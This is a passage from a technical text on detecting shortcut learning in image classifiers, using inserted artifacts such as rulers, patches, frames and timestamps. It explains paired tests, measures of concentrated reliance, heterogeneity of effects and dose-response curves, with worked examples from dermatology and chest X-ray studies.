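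Real collections often lack the contradicting images. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) with a chest drain, which is visible on later X-rays. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022) tested a pneumothorax classifier on 300 patients with the condition and 300 without. The AUC was 0.85 when all the patients with pneumothorax had drains and 0.77 when none did. On X-rays from another collection, the figures were 0.81 and 0.66. The drop suggests that the classifier uses the drain, but patients with and without drains may also differ in how visible the collapse is. None of the test images shows a drain in a patient without pneumothorax, where relying on the drain would cause a false alarm. Editing drains into healthy X-rays would supply such images.

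When contradicting examples exist, they allow a first check that takes fewer resources than generating edited copies. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, collects the training texts that contain a suspicious cue but have a different label from the one the cue suggests. It compares how often the classifier predicts the suggested label for these texts with how often it does so when the cue is absent. It then generates edited copies only for cues that show a significant difference. This check would not be possible with the ISIC archive, because none of its malignant images have patches.

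Researchers can also reverse an association without editing images, by choosing which photographs go into the training and test sets. One test in *SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) uses a split of ISIC images in which rulers appear in 81% of malignant and 31% of benign training images, but in 8% of malignant and 86% of benign test images. A classifier that relies on rulers should do badly on this test set, though the comparison is again unpaired.

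### A grid of classes and artifacts

Results for several classes and artifacts fit in a grid with one row per true class and one column per artifact. Each cell holds a measure computed only from image pairs for that class and artifact, such as the mean shift in the margin or the share of images that flipped into the attacked class. If each artifact has its own attacked class, the cells where the true class is the attacked class are the agreeing placements, and all the others are contradicting ones.

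*Mark My Words* (2023) placed Chinese characters, Latin characters, Hindi characters or numbers at random positions on ImageNet images. For each class, it computed the AUC for separating watermarked from normal images by that class's output, averaged over 20 models. An AUC near 1 means that the watermark raises the class's output, and an AUC near 0 means that it lowers it. Chinese characters had the strongest effect in both directions. Averaging over all classes would have moved the AUC towards 0.5, making the models appear almost insensitive to these characters. Because the AUC depends only on the order of the outputs, it can be compared across models with different logit scales.

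The rows and columns of a grid can both be diagnoses. *RoentMod* (2025) used a tool to add signs of disease to chest X-rays without any disease, and measured how much each added finding changed a model's predictions for every other finding. All the models tested gave different probabilities for findings that had not been added. For instance, adding fluid in the lungs changed the prediction for a hernia.

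One model, Ark+, treated a lung mass as evidence for every other finding, which suggests that it had learned the mass as a general sign of illness. Ark+ and another large model, ElixrB, also tended to report fluid in the lungs whatever the tool had added, which may be a response to the editing itself. Some of the other changes may be medically reasonable because certain diseases often occur together, so an unexpected shift in one cell of the grid is weaker evidence of a shortcut than a shift caused by a watermark would be.

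Zaigrajew and colleagues measured how written words affect a model's ability to recognise ten kinds of object. They printed a class name in transparent letters across images of another class. They tested CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from images with text, and DINOv2, which learns from images alone. The team trained a small classifier on top of each model with images that carried their own class name, to make it sensitive to the words. The table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, for two pairs.

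| Image | Word on the image | CLIP | SigLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | "husky" | 42 | 16 | 0 |
| Goldfish | "church" | 24 | 12 | 0 |

Zaigrajew and colleagues chose these pairs because the word reduced accuracy so much, so they are not typical of the 90 possible pairings of an image with the wrong word. If "husky" misled CLIP only on cats, its average effect over all ten classes would be 4.2 points, a tenth of its effect on cats. The team suggests that DINOv2 is unaffected because its training didn't encourage it to attend to text. The drops in accuracy don't show which wrong answers the classifier gave. If it treated the word as a label, it should have classified most of the misread cats as huskies, and a transition table would show whether it did.

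They also tried to remove the effect of the words by deleting a direction from each model's internal representation of the image, and measured how much of the fall in accuracy remained. For SigLIP, a direction found with AurA, one of the methods they compared, left 11% of the fall for cats and 49% for goldfish. These figures are very coarse because there were only 50 test images per class. The original falls were 8 cats and 6 goldfish, and the correction left roughly one cat and three goldfish wrong.

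### Correcting one class or all of them

An artifact for one class can resemble genuine evidence for another. In *From Hope to Safety*, Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023) added a camera-style timestamp to half of the ImageNet training images of the tench, a freshwater fish. To strengthen the effect, they also added it to 0.1% of the images from all classes and relabelled those as tench. Digits in the corner of a photograph are irrelevant to identifying a fish, but they resemble the display of a digital clock.

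They inserted the timestamp into every test image and ranked the 1,000 classes by how much their logits rose. The 20 classes with the largest rises included web sites, scoreboards and digital clocks. Eight classes were in the top 20 for all three networks tested, and all eight usually involve text or a screen. A few other top-20 classes, such as a breed of black dog, have no obvious connection to timestamps.

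Dreyer and colleagues then corrected the networks and compared accuracy on images without the timestamp, for these 20 classes and for randomly chosen ones. With a-ClArC, which can't be limited to one class, accuracy on the 20 classes fell markedly. For VGG-16, accuracy over all classes fell only from 68.7% to 67.7%. The 20 classes make up 2% of the test set, so even a loss of 10 points in each would lower total accuracy by only 0.2 points.

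RRR and a new method, RR-ClArC, can restrict the correction to the tench class, and both kept accuracy on the 20 classes about the same. When Dreyer and colleagues applied RR-ClArC to all classes, it lowered accuracy about as much as a-ClArC did. But p-ClArC raised accuracy on the 20 classes for ResNet-18. It sets the artifact's direction to its average level, so it adds some of the direction to images with less than average, which can help a class that depends on text.

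The design of RR-ClArC had to deal with the same cancellation that affects pooled shifts. Let *g*ₖ be the rate at which the logit of class *k* changes along the artifact's direction. To correct a single class, the method adds *g*ₖ² for that class to the training objective, as a penalty. The obvious way to correct all classes together is to penalise the square of the sum,

(*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*_K)²,

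but if the timestamp raises one logit at a rate of 3 and lowers another at the same rate, this penalty is zero and the network has no reason to change. Dreyer and colleagues therefore give each *g*ₖ a random plus or minus sign for each image. The products of different classes then average out to zero, and the average penalty is

*g*₁² + *g*₂² + … + *g*_K²,

which is 18 in the example. In their tests, random signs gave slightly better corrections than adding all the classes with the same sign.

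## When a small average hides strong reliance on a few inputs

Averages can hide reliance even within a single class. Suppose a tester inserts a patch into 1,000 photographs of melanomas and runs two classifiers on the pairs. For Model A, the patch lowers the melanoma logit of every photograph by 0.16. For Model B, it lowers the melanoma logit of 20 photographs by 8 and leaves the other 980 unchanged. Model B's mean shift is also −0.16, because 20 × 8 / 1,000 = 0.16.

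With a threshold of 0, the patch makes Model A miss a melanoma only if the clean logit was at most 0.16, when the model was almost undecided anyway. The patch can make Model B miss a melanoma with a clean logit as high as 8. For a lesion with a clean logit of 5, it would cut Model B's melanoma probability from 0.993 to 0.047.

### Dilution, cancellation and compression

Model B's average is small because the 980 unaffected photographs dilute the effect on the other 20. The amount of dilution depends on the test set. If the set had contained only 100 photographs, including the same 20, the mean shift would have been −1.6.

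A few extreme cases can also produce an average that describes hardly any of the others. *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations* (2020) gives the example of a treatment meant to lower some outcome, with an average effect of −0.1. Among the 90% of people with the worst responses, the outcome rises by 0.184 on average, so the other 10% must have an average effect of about −2.7.

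Cancellation happens when shifts in opposite directions offset each other. Gkolemis, Dalamagas and colleagues (2023), in *RHALE*, give a small example in which an output *Y* depends on three inputs, each drawn evenly from between −1 and 1:

*Y* = 0.2*X*₁ − 5*X*₂ + 10*X*₂ · [*X*₃ > 0] + noise.

The bracket is 1 when *X*₃ is positive and 0 otherwise. Increasing *X*₂ by one unit lowers *Y* by 5 when *X*₃ is negative and raises it by 5 when *X*₃ is positive. The average effect is zero, even though *X*₂ affects *Y* in every case. Gkolemis and colleagues therefore report the standard deviation of the individual effects, which is 5 here, beside their mean.

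They measure effects through tiny changes, and a tiny change in *X*₃ almost never affects *Y*, so their mean and standard deviation for *X*₃ are both zero. Switching *X*₃ from negative to positive, as a tester switches an artifact on, shifts *Y* by 10*X*₂. These shifts average zero because *X*₂ is negative as often as positive, but their mean absolute size is 5. A paired test that recorded the spread of the shifts would detect the effect.

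Real classifiers also show opposite effects. In *Spuriosity Rankings*, Wang, Moayeri and colleagues (2022) tested 89 models on 357 ImageNet classes, using features that tend to accompany an object, such as the water around an otter. For each class, they compared accuracy on the ten validation images where such features were most prominent with accuracy on the ten where they were least prominent. Averaged over the classes, every model was more accurate on the images with the most prominent features. Yet in 15.7% of the classes, accuracy was lower on those images. For car wheels it was 54.2 points lower, because the body of a car, which often accompanies a wheel, is also evidence for the car classes.

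Part of this reversal comes from the labels. In the five classes with the largest reversals, 80% of the images with the most prominent features contained several objects, compared with 8% of those with the least prominent features. If a photograph of a whole car is labelled "car wheel", a model that predicts "car" has made only a small mistake. Making the feature both more and less prominent in the same image would separate the two explanations better than comparing different images.

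Saturation shrinks probability shifts that start near 0 or 1. If Model B's 20 photographs have clean logits of 12, the patch lowers them to 4, and their melanoma probability falls from almost 1 to 0.982. Averaged over all 1,000 photographs, the probability shift is −0.0004. With clean logits of 4, it would be −0.019, about fifty times as large, although the patch would still lower each logit by 8.

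### Black frames and rulers on 884 lesions

*Towards explainable classifiers using the counterfactual approach* (Mikołajczyk, Grochowski and Kwasigroch, 2020) reports a paired test on 884 randomly chosen photographs of benign and malignant lesions. The classifier was DenseNet121, a standard image network, trained to output 0 for benign and 1 for malignant lesions. Its AUC on test images was 0.869.

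They first looked for artifacts worth testing. They computed a heatmap for each photograph, reduced the photograph to 10 numbers and the heatmap to 20, and clustered the combined lists into four groups. One group contained mostly photographs with the black frames that some skin microscopes leave around the picture. Another contained mostly light-coloured lesions, often with a ruler beside them.

They then added the same black frame to every photograph. In separate tests they added rulers, varying the size, angle and position slightly, and red circles at random places. The red circles served as a comparison because they don't occur in the original collection. The table gives the change in the classifier's output in percentage points.

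| Inserted artifact | True class | Average change | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black frame | Malignant | 30.77 | 62.43 |
| Black frame | Benign | 32.04 | 63.66 |
| Ruler | Malignant | 2.21 | 22.01 |
| Ruler | Benign | 1.23 | 19.91 |
| Red circle | Malignant | 2.27 | 15.51 |
| Red circle | Benign | 1.50 | 12.78 |

The frames usually covered no part of the lesion, yet they moved the output by almost a third of the scale. At a threshold of 0.5, the number of benign lesions classified as malignant rose from 31 to 228. Mikołajczyk and colleagues divide the increase of 197 by all 884 lesions, which gives 22.3%. If some of the 884 were malignant, the rate among benign lesions was higher.

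The rulers seem to have a smaller effect on average, but the prediction for at least one malignant lesion moved by 22 points, and the predictions for a few lesions in each class changed from "malignant" to "benign".

The mean and maximum change leave most of the distribution unknown. Suppose the mean is taken over absolute changes. For 1,000 malignant lesions, a mean of 2.2 points and a maximum of 22 could arise because one lesion moved by 22 points and the others by about 2.2, or because 100 lesions moved by 22 points and the other 900 did not move. At least one lesion and at most 10% of them (2.21/22.01) moved by the full 22 points, and at most 22% moved by 10 points or more. If the mean is instead taken over signed changes, it could also be small because increases and decreases cancelled.

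For the frames, the mean and maximum are more informative. If a share *s* of the malignant lesions moved by more than 10 points, the mean can be at most 62.43*s* + 10(1 − *s*). A mean of 30.77 therefore implies that the frame changed the classifier's output by more than 10 points for at least about 40% of the malignant lesions.

The maximum tends to grow with the number of photographs, so a maximum over 884 lesions is not comparable with one over 100. It can also come from one badly placed ruler. On average, the rulers moved the output about as much as the red circles did, so the maximum is the only evidence that rulers matter more. Without the values between the average and the maximum, a reader cannot tell whether the classifier learned something about rulers or reacted to a few unlucky insertions.

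Averaging over several versions of an artifact raises the same problem. In the 2022 study by Mikołajczyk and colleagues, the figure of 81 predictions flipped by a ruler was an average over five rulers, and the median was only 29. Three of the rulers therefore flipped at most 29 predictions each, and the other two caused at least 78% of the flips. A tester who had picked one of the three weaker rulers would have found a flip rate below 0.4%. Hair of medium density gave much more even results, with a mean of 27 flips and a median of 26.

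### Measures of concentration

A tester who has kept the shift for every input can describe how unevenly the shifts are distributed across inputs. The measures below use the absolute value of each shift. When the attacked class is known, the tester can instead use only the movement towards that class.

- The sorted plot shows the sizes in increasing order against their percentile, so that the strongest reactions are at the right-hand end.
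- An upper quantile, such as the 95th percentile, is the size that 95% of the pairs do not exceed.
- The mean of the worst 5% is the average size among the most strongly affected twentieth of the pairs.
- The top share is the sum of the largest *k*% of sizes divided by the sum of all of them.

*The Sorted Effects Method* (2015) proposed the sorted plot for effects that vary between people and applied it to the gender wage gap. For Model A, the plot is flat at 0.16. For Model B, it stays at zero until the 98th percentile and then jumps to 8.

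| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean size | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Median size | 0.16 | 0 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 1.12 |
| 95th percentile | 0.16 | 0 |
| 99th percentile | 0.16 | 8 |
| Mean of the worst 5% | 0.16 | 3.2 |
| Share of the top 5% | 5% | 100% |

The 95th percentile misses Model B's reliance entirely because the artifact changes the model's output on only 2% of the photographs. The mean of the worst 5% includes these photographs, but it also includes 30 unaffected ones, which dilute it from 8 to 3.2. The sorted plot doesn't require a cut-off.

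In finance, the mean of the worst cases goes by the name conditional value at risk. Kallus (2022), in *Treatment Effect Risk*, uses a definition that also works when the chosen share is not a whole number of cases. Turned round so that large values are the bad ones, it is

worst-case mean = minimum over *β* of [ *β* + (1/(*αn*)) × Σ max(*dᵢ* − *β*, 0) ],

where *dᵢ* is the size of shift *i*, *n* the number of pairs and *α* the share. In the ten-lesion table, the sizes in logits are 4, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1 and four zeros. The worst 25% is two and a half lesions. The minimum is at *β* = 2 and equals 2 + (2 + 1)/2.5 = 3.2. Counting M4 and M5 fully and B5 by half gives the same result, (4 + 3 + 1)/2.5.

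M4 and M5 are two of the ten pairs, but they account for 7 of the 12 units of total logit shift (58%) and 66% of the total shift on the probability scale. If the shift had been equal for all ten lesions, these two would account for 20%.

The top share doesn't change when a correction procedure halves all the logits, which makes it convenient for comparing models. But it doesn't measure the strength of the effect. If the artifact slightly changes a model's output on two photographs and has no effect on the rest, the top share is 100%. The mean of the worst 5% should therefore appear beside it.

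The logit and probability scales can also rank different photographs as the most affected. The logit ranking is better for finding where the model depends most on the artifact, and the probability ranking is better for finding where the artifact has a practical effect on the prediction.

Detecting rare reactions also requires a large test set. If the tester had drawn 100 of Model B's 1,000 pairs at random, the sample would have had a 12% chance of missing all 20 affected photographs. In that case, every measure in the table would have been zero except the top share, which is undefined when there are no shifts.

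### Why some images react more than others

A tester can compare the most and least affected photographs to look for features that distinguish them, as *The Sorted Effects Method* does with people.

One such feature is closeness to the decision boundary. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, prove a limit on which images can flip. Let *γ* be the clean margin, meaning the lead of the predicted class over its nearest rival in logits. For a flip, some rival has to gain at least *γ* on the predicted class. That gain is at most the size of the change in the predicted class's logit plus the size of the change in the rival's. The sum of these two is at most √2 times ‖Δ‖, the square root of the sum of all the squared logit changes. A flip is therefore possible only if

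*γ* ≤ √2 × ‖Δ‖.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient for the answer to change. In the earlier table of melanoma, mole and keratosis, the clean margin is 2. In outcome A all three logits rise by 1, so √2 × ‖Δ‖ is about 2.4 and the condition holds, but the answer stays the same because no class gains on another.

The same logit shift can flip the prediction for an input near the decision boundary but not for one farther away, as in the language models that Yao and colleagues tested. Closeness to the boundary doesn't by itself explain a larger logit shift, so a tester who finds high flip rates among borderline lesions should check whether their logit shifts are also larger.

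Kalita and Singh also turn their inequality into a guarantee that needs only the clean version of a new image. For each calibration image, they compute √2 × ‖Δ‖ for several edits and keep the largest value. With 99 calibration images and an accepted error of 5%, they set the limit at the 95th smallest of these values. They certify a new image as safe if its clean margin exceeds this limit. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, the chance that they certify it and an edit still flips it is at most 5%. The bound held in all 84 runs with six mild edits, such as slight rotation and blur.

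A tester could use inserting the artifact as the edit, but the guarantee would give little protection against concentrated reliance. For Model B, usually only about two of the 99 calibration photographs would react to the patch, so the limit would be zero. The tester would then certify every photograph, including the 20 dangerous ones, and the guarantee would still hold because 2% is less than 5%.

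A classifier may also rely strongly on an artifact in a few inputs because their genuine evidence is weak. If a lesion is blurred or atypical, the artifact may be the clearest feature left. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026) offer indirect support in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*. They trained classifiers on five image collections with planted false correlations, such as one between melanoma and the archive that a photograph came from. They then used heatmaps to find the parts of each image that supported the real task, and covered an eighth of the image there. They measured bias as the difference in accuracy between the best and worst subgroups, where a subgroup is a combination of class and misleading feature.

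Covering the task-relevant parts widened this difference substantially. It also lowered accuracy more than covering random parts did, except for one type of network on the skin images. This would be expected if the classifiers rely on the false correlation when the real evidence is missing. But Achara and colleagues do not consider the tests conclusive, because a partly covered image is unlike anything in the training data. They also did not insert an artifact into the covered images. A direct test would blur the lesion in steps and measure the shift the same patch causes at each step.

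The artifact may also be hard to see in some images. Dreyer and colleagues added a timestamp to ImageNet photographs and compared the activations in a hidden layer with and without it. The timestamp barely changed the activations for some photographs, for example when black digits fell on a dark background. The change in activations for a single photograph therefore matched their estimate of the artifact's direction less well than the average change over all photographs did.

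Photographs in which the artifact barely stands out dilute the mean shift but show little about reliance, because the model has hardly received the artifact. Inserting the artifact at one fixed opacity does not give every image the same effective dose, so the tester can record the contrast between the artifact and its surroundings for each image, or choose a colour that stands out everywhere. Mohammad and Younis found a more extreme case with vision-language models, where LLaVA-1.5 could not read the words they pasted onto the pictures. A model that cannot read a label may ignore it in the test but still follow a larger one.

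### Varying treatment effects in medicine

Medical researchers call this problem heterogeneity of treatment effects. *Dealing with heterogeneity of treatment effects* calls it quantitative when the effects differ in size but share a direction, and qualitative when a treatment helps some patients and harms others. Averaging dilutes the large effects in the first case and cancels opposing effects in the second.

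An ordinary trial cannot check for this directly, because each patient receives either the treatment or the placebo and researchers see only one of the two outcomes. Kallus gives an example in which outcomes with and without treatment follow the same bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If each patient would have had the same outcome either way, the treatment does nothing. If a patient's two outcomes are unrelated, the worst-affected tenth of patients lose about 2.5 on average, and if the two outcomes are exact opposites, they lose about 3.5. The trial would produce the same data in all three cases, so Kallus uses what researchers know about the patients beforehand to set limits on the loss.

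*What's the Harm?* (2022) derives similar limits for the share of people whom a change harms. In the ten-lesion table, the pairs show that the patch spoiled two of the ten diagnoses. Unpaired data would give only a range. Suppose a tester had measured 90% accuracy on one group of lesions without patches and 80% on a different but comparable group with them. The patch must then have spoiled at least 10% of the diagnoses to cause the fall, and it cannot have spoiled more than the 20% that were wrong with the patch.

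*On the treatment effect heterogeneity of antidepressants in major depression* lists what a single patient's change over time reflects besides the treatment, including the placebo effect, spontaneous recovery and regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones. A classifier with fixed parameters normally returns the same output every time it receives the same file, so spontaneous recovery cannot explain a difference between its outputs on the clean copy and the artifact copy. But regression to the mean still affects the test because the edit varies. A ruler may land closer to the lesion in one photograph than in another, or blend less well with the skin.

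### Retesting the worst cases

Each measured shift depends on how strongly the model reacts to the artifact in that photograph and on chance details of how the artifact was inserted. The largest shifts therefore tend to be ones that these chance details inflated.

Suppose that the artifact lowers the logit of each of 1,000 photographs by 0.5, and that random differences in its placement add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The 50 photographs with the largest drops will have an average shift of about −2.6, even though all the photographs are equally susceptible. If the tester inserts the artifact into those 50 again, at a new position and angle, their average shift will be about −0.5.

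If the photographs also differ in susceptibility, again with a standard deviation of 1, the worst 5% will average about −3.4 with the first copy and about −2.0 with the fresh one. They are still far worse than the overall mean, so they really are more susceptible, but the first measurement exaggerated the difference. The tester should use the first copy only to choose the photographs and the second to measure their reaction. Running the original files again would not help, because a deterministic model would return the same outputs.

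A fresh copy can confirm that these 50 photographs react strongly, but not why. If the tester notices that many of them show pale skin, that may be a coincidence, since many other features could have stood out instead. In *Understanding heterogeneity of treatment effect in critical care trials*, Tirupakuzhi Vijayaraghavan, Besen and colleagues (2026) recall a well-known warning from a trial of heart attack treatments, which included an analysis of aspirin's effect by patients' zodiac signs. They recommend a checklist that includes whether researchers predicted the direction of the difference in advance and whether earlier evidence supports it.

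Achara and colleagues guarded against coincidence by splitting their test images in half. They sorted one half into groups by the patterns in their heatmaps and measured each group's error rate. They then ranked the images in the other half by the error rates of the groups they resembled most. The top-ranked 20% contained well over 20% of the errors. A tester could do the same with shifts, using half of the pairs to describe the susceptible type of photograph and the other half to check whether that type has larger shifts.

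Another reason to test a corrected model on new copies of the artifact is that a model that had learned to ignore only the training copies would pass a test that reused them. Mikołajczyk-Bareła, Ferlin and Grochowski (2023), in *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation*, corrected classifiers by inserting artifacts at random into the training images of all classes. They used six black frames for training and five others for evaluation. For a face classifier, they used 30 pairs of glasses for training and eight others for evaluation.

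## Response to artifact size, opacity and position

A model that changes its diagnosis when a large, opaque patch is added might ignore a patch half that size, or it might react even to a barely visible one. A test with one fixed artifact therefore gives only one point on a dose-response curve, which relates the model's output to the artifact's strength. *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning* (2025), a study of networks that learn several tasks in turn, used one high-contrast patch in a fixed position and acknowledges this limit. Its results may overstate the effect of subtler artifacts.

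Drawing the curve takes four steps:

1. Choose one property to vary, such as opacity, and fix the others.
2. Make a series of copies of each image, from no artifact to the strongest dose, in equal steps.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Plot the output against the dose for each image, and then the average over all images.

The copy with no artifact should pass through the same editing software as the others. Otherwise a jump at the first dose may come from, say, a change in image compression.

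### Fading the artifact in

Opacity is the easiest property to vary, because the artifact keeps its place, shape and size. Let *x* be the value of a pixel in the original image and *a* its value in the artifact. Let *m* be 1 for pixels inside the artifact and 0 for those outside, and let *α* be the opacity, between 0 and 1. The new pixel value is

*x*′ = (1 − *m*) · *x* + *m* · [(1 − *α*) · *x* + *α* · *a*].

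The artifact is invisible at *α* = 0 and fully opaque at *α* = 1. *Disrupting Model Training with Adversarial Shortcuts* (Evtimov, Covert and colleagues, 2021) used this formula with white digits as the artifact.

Suppose a skin pixel has a brightness of 200 and the patch has a brightness of 40. The blended pixel has a brightness of 160 at an opacity of 0.25 and 120 at an opacity of 0.5. The change is *α* · (*a* − *x*), so it depends on contrast as well as opacity. A patch with a brightness of 190 would change the same pixel by at most 10. If contrast varies a lot between images, the tester can plot the output against the average change in pixel value instead of opacity.

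### What the shape of the curve suggests

A flat curve suggests that the model does not use the artifact in these images. *DDxBasis* (2026), a method for explaining medical classifiers, gives an example from chest X-rays, where rotated films have black corners. The classifier's AUC was 0.046 higher when the rotation agreed with the diagnosis than when it contradicted it. Filling in the corners shrank them from 4.6% of the film to 0.2%, but the gap remained, at 0.051. The gap must therefore have come from something in those films other than the corners.

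A curve that falls or rises steadily on the logit scale suggests that the model adds the artifact to its other evidence, so a fainter patch does proportionally less harm. A sudden jump suggests that the model treats the artifact as either present or absent. Strengthening the patch beyond that point makes little difference.

A jump in probability can also come from a steady change in the logit. Suppose a melanoma logit falls linearly from 6 to −6 as the artifact's opacity rises from 0 to 1. The probability falls from 0.998 to 0.917 over the first 30% of the range, then to 0.083 over the next 40%. The tester should therefore check the logits before concluding that the model has a threshold for noticing the artifact.

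Averaging can hide abrupt changes in individual predictions. If ten images each jump from "melanoma" to "benign" at a different opacity, the average curve slopes gently even though no single image responds that way. Penzel and Denzler saw this when they darkened or lightened the fur in ten cat images and ten dog images, and the classifier's answers flipped at different edit strengths. The same setting on their image generator also changed some coats more than others. With a generator, the tester should measure the dose in the finished image rather than rely on the setting.

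Some curves fall and then rise, or the reverse. Penzel and Denzler imagine a classifier that estimates age from a photograph of a young person with brown hair. As the hair turns grey, the predicted age rises, but it may fall again once the hair is completely white, because some young people dye their hair white. Comparing only brown hair with white hair would then show no effect. An artifact could produce a similar curve if its strongest version no longer looked like anything in the training data.

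### The dose at which a prediction flips

The flip dose of an image is the smallest dose at which the model's answer differs from its answer on the clean copy. If the answer never changes, the image has no flip dose. The flip rate can then be plotted against the dose.

In the ten-lesion table, the artifact copies have a patch at full opacity. If each shift is proportional to opacity, the logit of M4 at opacity *α* is 2 − 4*α*, which falls below 0 when *α* exceeds 1/2. The logit of M5 is 1 − 3*α*, which crosses 0 at 1/3, and that of B5 is 1 − 2*α*, which crosses 0 at 1/2. The predictions for the other seven lesions don't flip at any opacity.

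| Opacity | Logit of M4 | Logit of M5 | Logit of B5 | Flip rate, all ten lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 10% |
| 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 30% |
| 0.8 | −1.2 | −1.4 | −0.6 | 30% |
| 1 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 | 30% |

The flip rate jumps from 0 to 10% just past a dose of 1/3, and to 30% just past 1/2. A coarse series of doses can only show which two tested doses each jump lies between.

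A useful summary is the median flip dose among the pairs that flip, which resembles the median effective dose in pharmacology. Here the flip doses are 1/3, 1/2 and 1/2, so the median is 1/2. It leaves out the lesions that never flip, so a model with one flip in a thousand pairs could have the same value. It also depends on the strongest dose tested. If testing had stopped at an opacity of 0.4, only M5 would have flipped and the median would have been 1/3. The flip rate at the strongest dose should therefore appear beside the median.

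When the shift is linear in the dose, the flip dose is the clean logit divided by the size of the full shift. Halving every logit halves both numbers and leaves the flip dose unchanged, so it is useful for comparing a model before and after correction. But M4 and B5 have the same flip dose even though the patch shifts M4 twice as far, because M4's clean logit is also twice as far from the threshold. Like the flip rate, the flip dose can therefore improve when a correction only makes the model more certain.

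If a curve crosses the threshold only once, the tester can find the flip dose by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. Seven runs narrow the interval to 1/128 of the full range. But if the curve falls and then rises again, the classifier's answer may flip at a low dose and return to the original at a higher one, so this search can miss the flip.

Some explanation tools search for a similar point without the user specifying which feature to change. A counterfactual explainer alters an image as little as possible until the classifier's answer changes. In an example from *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), the explainer was applied to a classifier of smiling faces. It made a watermark more opaque instead of editing the mouth, which suggests that the classifier was using the watermark.

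### Penzel and Denzler's gradient score

Penzel and Denzler reduce a dose-response curve to one number. Their first experiment used an image generator that edits photographs according to written instructions, such as making a dog's fur black. One setting controls how closely the generator follows the instruction. They raised it from 1.05 to 14.7 in steps of 0.15, which produced 92 versions of the same photograph with increasingly dark fur. They call such a series a gradual intervention.

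Their score, the expected property gradient magnitude, is the average steepness of the curve, ignoring its direction:

E[|∇*F*|] = (1/*K*) · Σ |∇*F*(*I*ₓ)|.

Here *K* is the number of equally spaced doses, *I*ₓ is the image at dose *x*, *F* is the model's output (usually a probability), and ∇*F* is the slope of the output at that dose. The estimated slope is half the difference between the outputs one step before and one step after. At either end of the series, it is the difference between the output there and the output at the only neighbouring dose. A score of 0.01 means the output changes by an average of one percentage point per step. With only two doses, the score equals the absolute probability shift.

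The following table shows the formula's results for four invented curves. Each covers 11 opacities from 0 to 1 and starts at a melanoma probability of 0.9.

| Curve | Change from no patch to full opacity | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Falls steadily to 0.1 | −0.8 | 0.080 |
| Drops from 0.9 to 0.1 between opacities 0.5 and 0.6 | −0.8 | 0.073 |
| Falls steadily to 0.1 at opacity 0.5, then returns steadily to 0.9 | 0 | 0.145 |

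The score detects the last curve, which an ordinary paired comparison at full opacity would miss, but it hardly separates the steady fall from the sudden drop. When a curve only falls or only rises, the changes between neighbouring doses add up to the total change, whatever path the curve takes. The score multiplied by *K* equals that total plus half the change in the first step and half the change in the last. For such curves, the score therefore reflects little more than the total probability shift.

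We can tell the two apart with a second number, the largest change between neighbouring doses divided by the total change. It is 0.1 for the steady fall and 1 for the sudden drop.

A classifier can also score highly because its output goes up and down as the dose changes, even if its answer stays the same. In the fur experiment, Penzel and Denzler compared three classifiers of cats and dogs, one trained on ordinary photographs, one on dark cats and light dogs, and one on light cats and dark dogs. When the researchers darkened a dog's fur, the two biased classifiers changed their answers and scored 0.0109 and 0.0110. The unbiased classifier always answered "dog" but still scored 0.0099. Its probability of "cat" never passed 0.5, so a steady rise over 92 doses would have given a score of at most about 0.0054. Its output must therefore have gone up and down.

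### Shuffling the doses

Noise can also produce a high score, so Penzel and Denzler add a significance test. They shuffle the model's outputs along the dose axis and recompute the score, repeating this 10,000 times. If the original score is unusual among the shuffled ones at the 1% level, they conclude that the output changes systematically with the dose.

The original score can be unusually low or high compared with the shuffled scores. The steady fall in the table scores 0.080, while shuffled versions of it average about 0.19 because shuffling puts high and low outputs next to each other.

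The test therefore detects whether a model's outputs follow the order of the series, not how much they change. Neighbouring images in the series are almost identical, so a model's outputs on them tend to be almost identical too, and even a trivial drift can be smooth enough to count as significant. When Penzel and Denzler darkened the background instead of the fur, the classifier trained on dark cats scored 0.00006, which adds up to about half a percentage point over 92 doses, yet the test still found the effect significant. A tester should use the test to rule out noise and judge the importance of the effect from its size.

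Penzel and Denzler estimate the slope at each dose from the outputs at the doses on either side. If the output alternates between two values from one dose to the next, those two outputs are equal, so the estimated slope is zero despite the changes. For their zigzag example, they instead used the difference in output between each dose and the next.

### Coloured patches on ten melanomas

Penzel and Denzler also applied the score to skin lesion classifiers. They trained four types of network on equal numbers of melanomas and benign moles from the ISIC archive. In the biased training data, half of the moles had coloured patches beside them, and in the unbiased data none did. They also tested the networks before any training on skin lesions, when they had been trained only on ImageNet.

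They then picked ten melanoma images at random from those that both the biased and the unbiased networks classified correctly. They gradually blended five patches into each image, one at a time. The patches came from photographs outside the training and test data. The table gives the average scores.

| Network | Unbiased training data | Biased training data | ImageNet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.00061 | 0.00531 | 0.00062 |
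| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.00018 | 0.00495 | 0.00066 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 0.00001 | 0.00519 | 0.00081 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.00016 | 0.00208 | 0.00129 |

The biased ResNet18 scored almost nine times as high as the unbiased one. Over 100 steps, for example, its score would mean a total movement of about 0.53 in probability, against 0.06 for the unbiased network. For ConvNeXt-S the ratio is about 500, mostly because the unbiased score is so close to zero. The difference between the biased and unbiased scores is a fairer way to compare the two networks, and it is similar for both, at 0.0047 for ResNet18 and 0.0052 for ConvNeXt-S.

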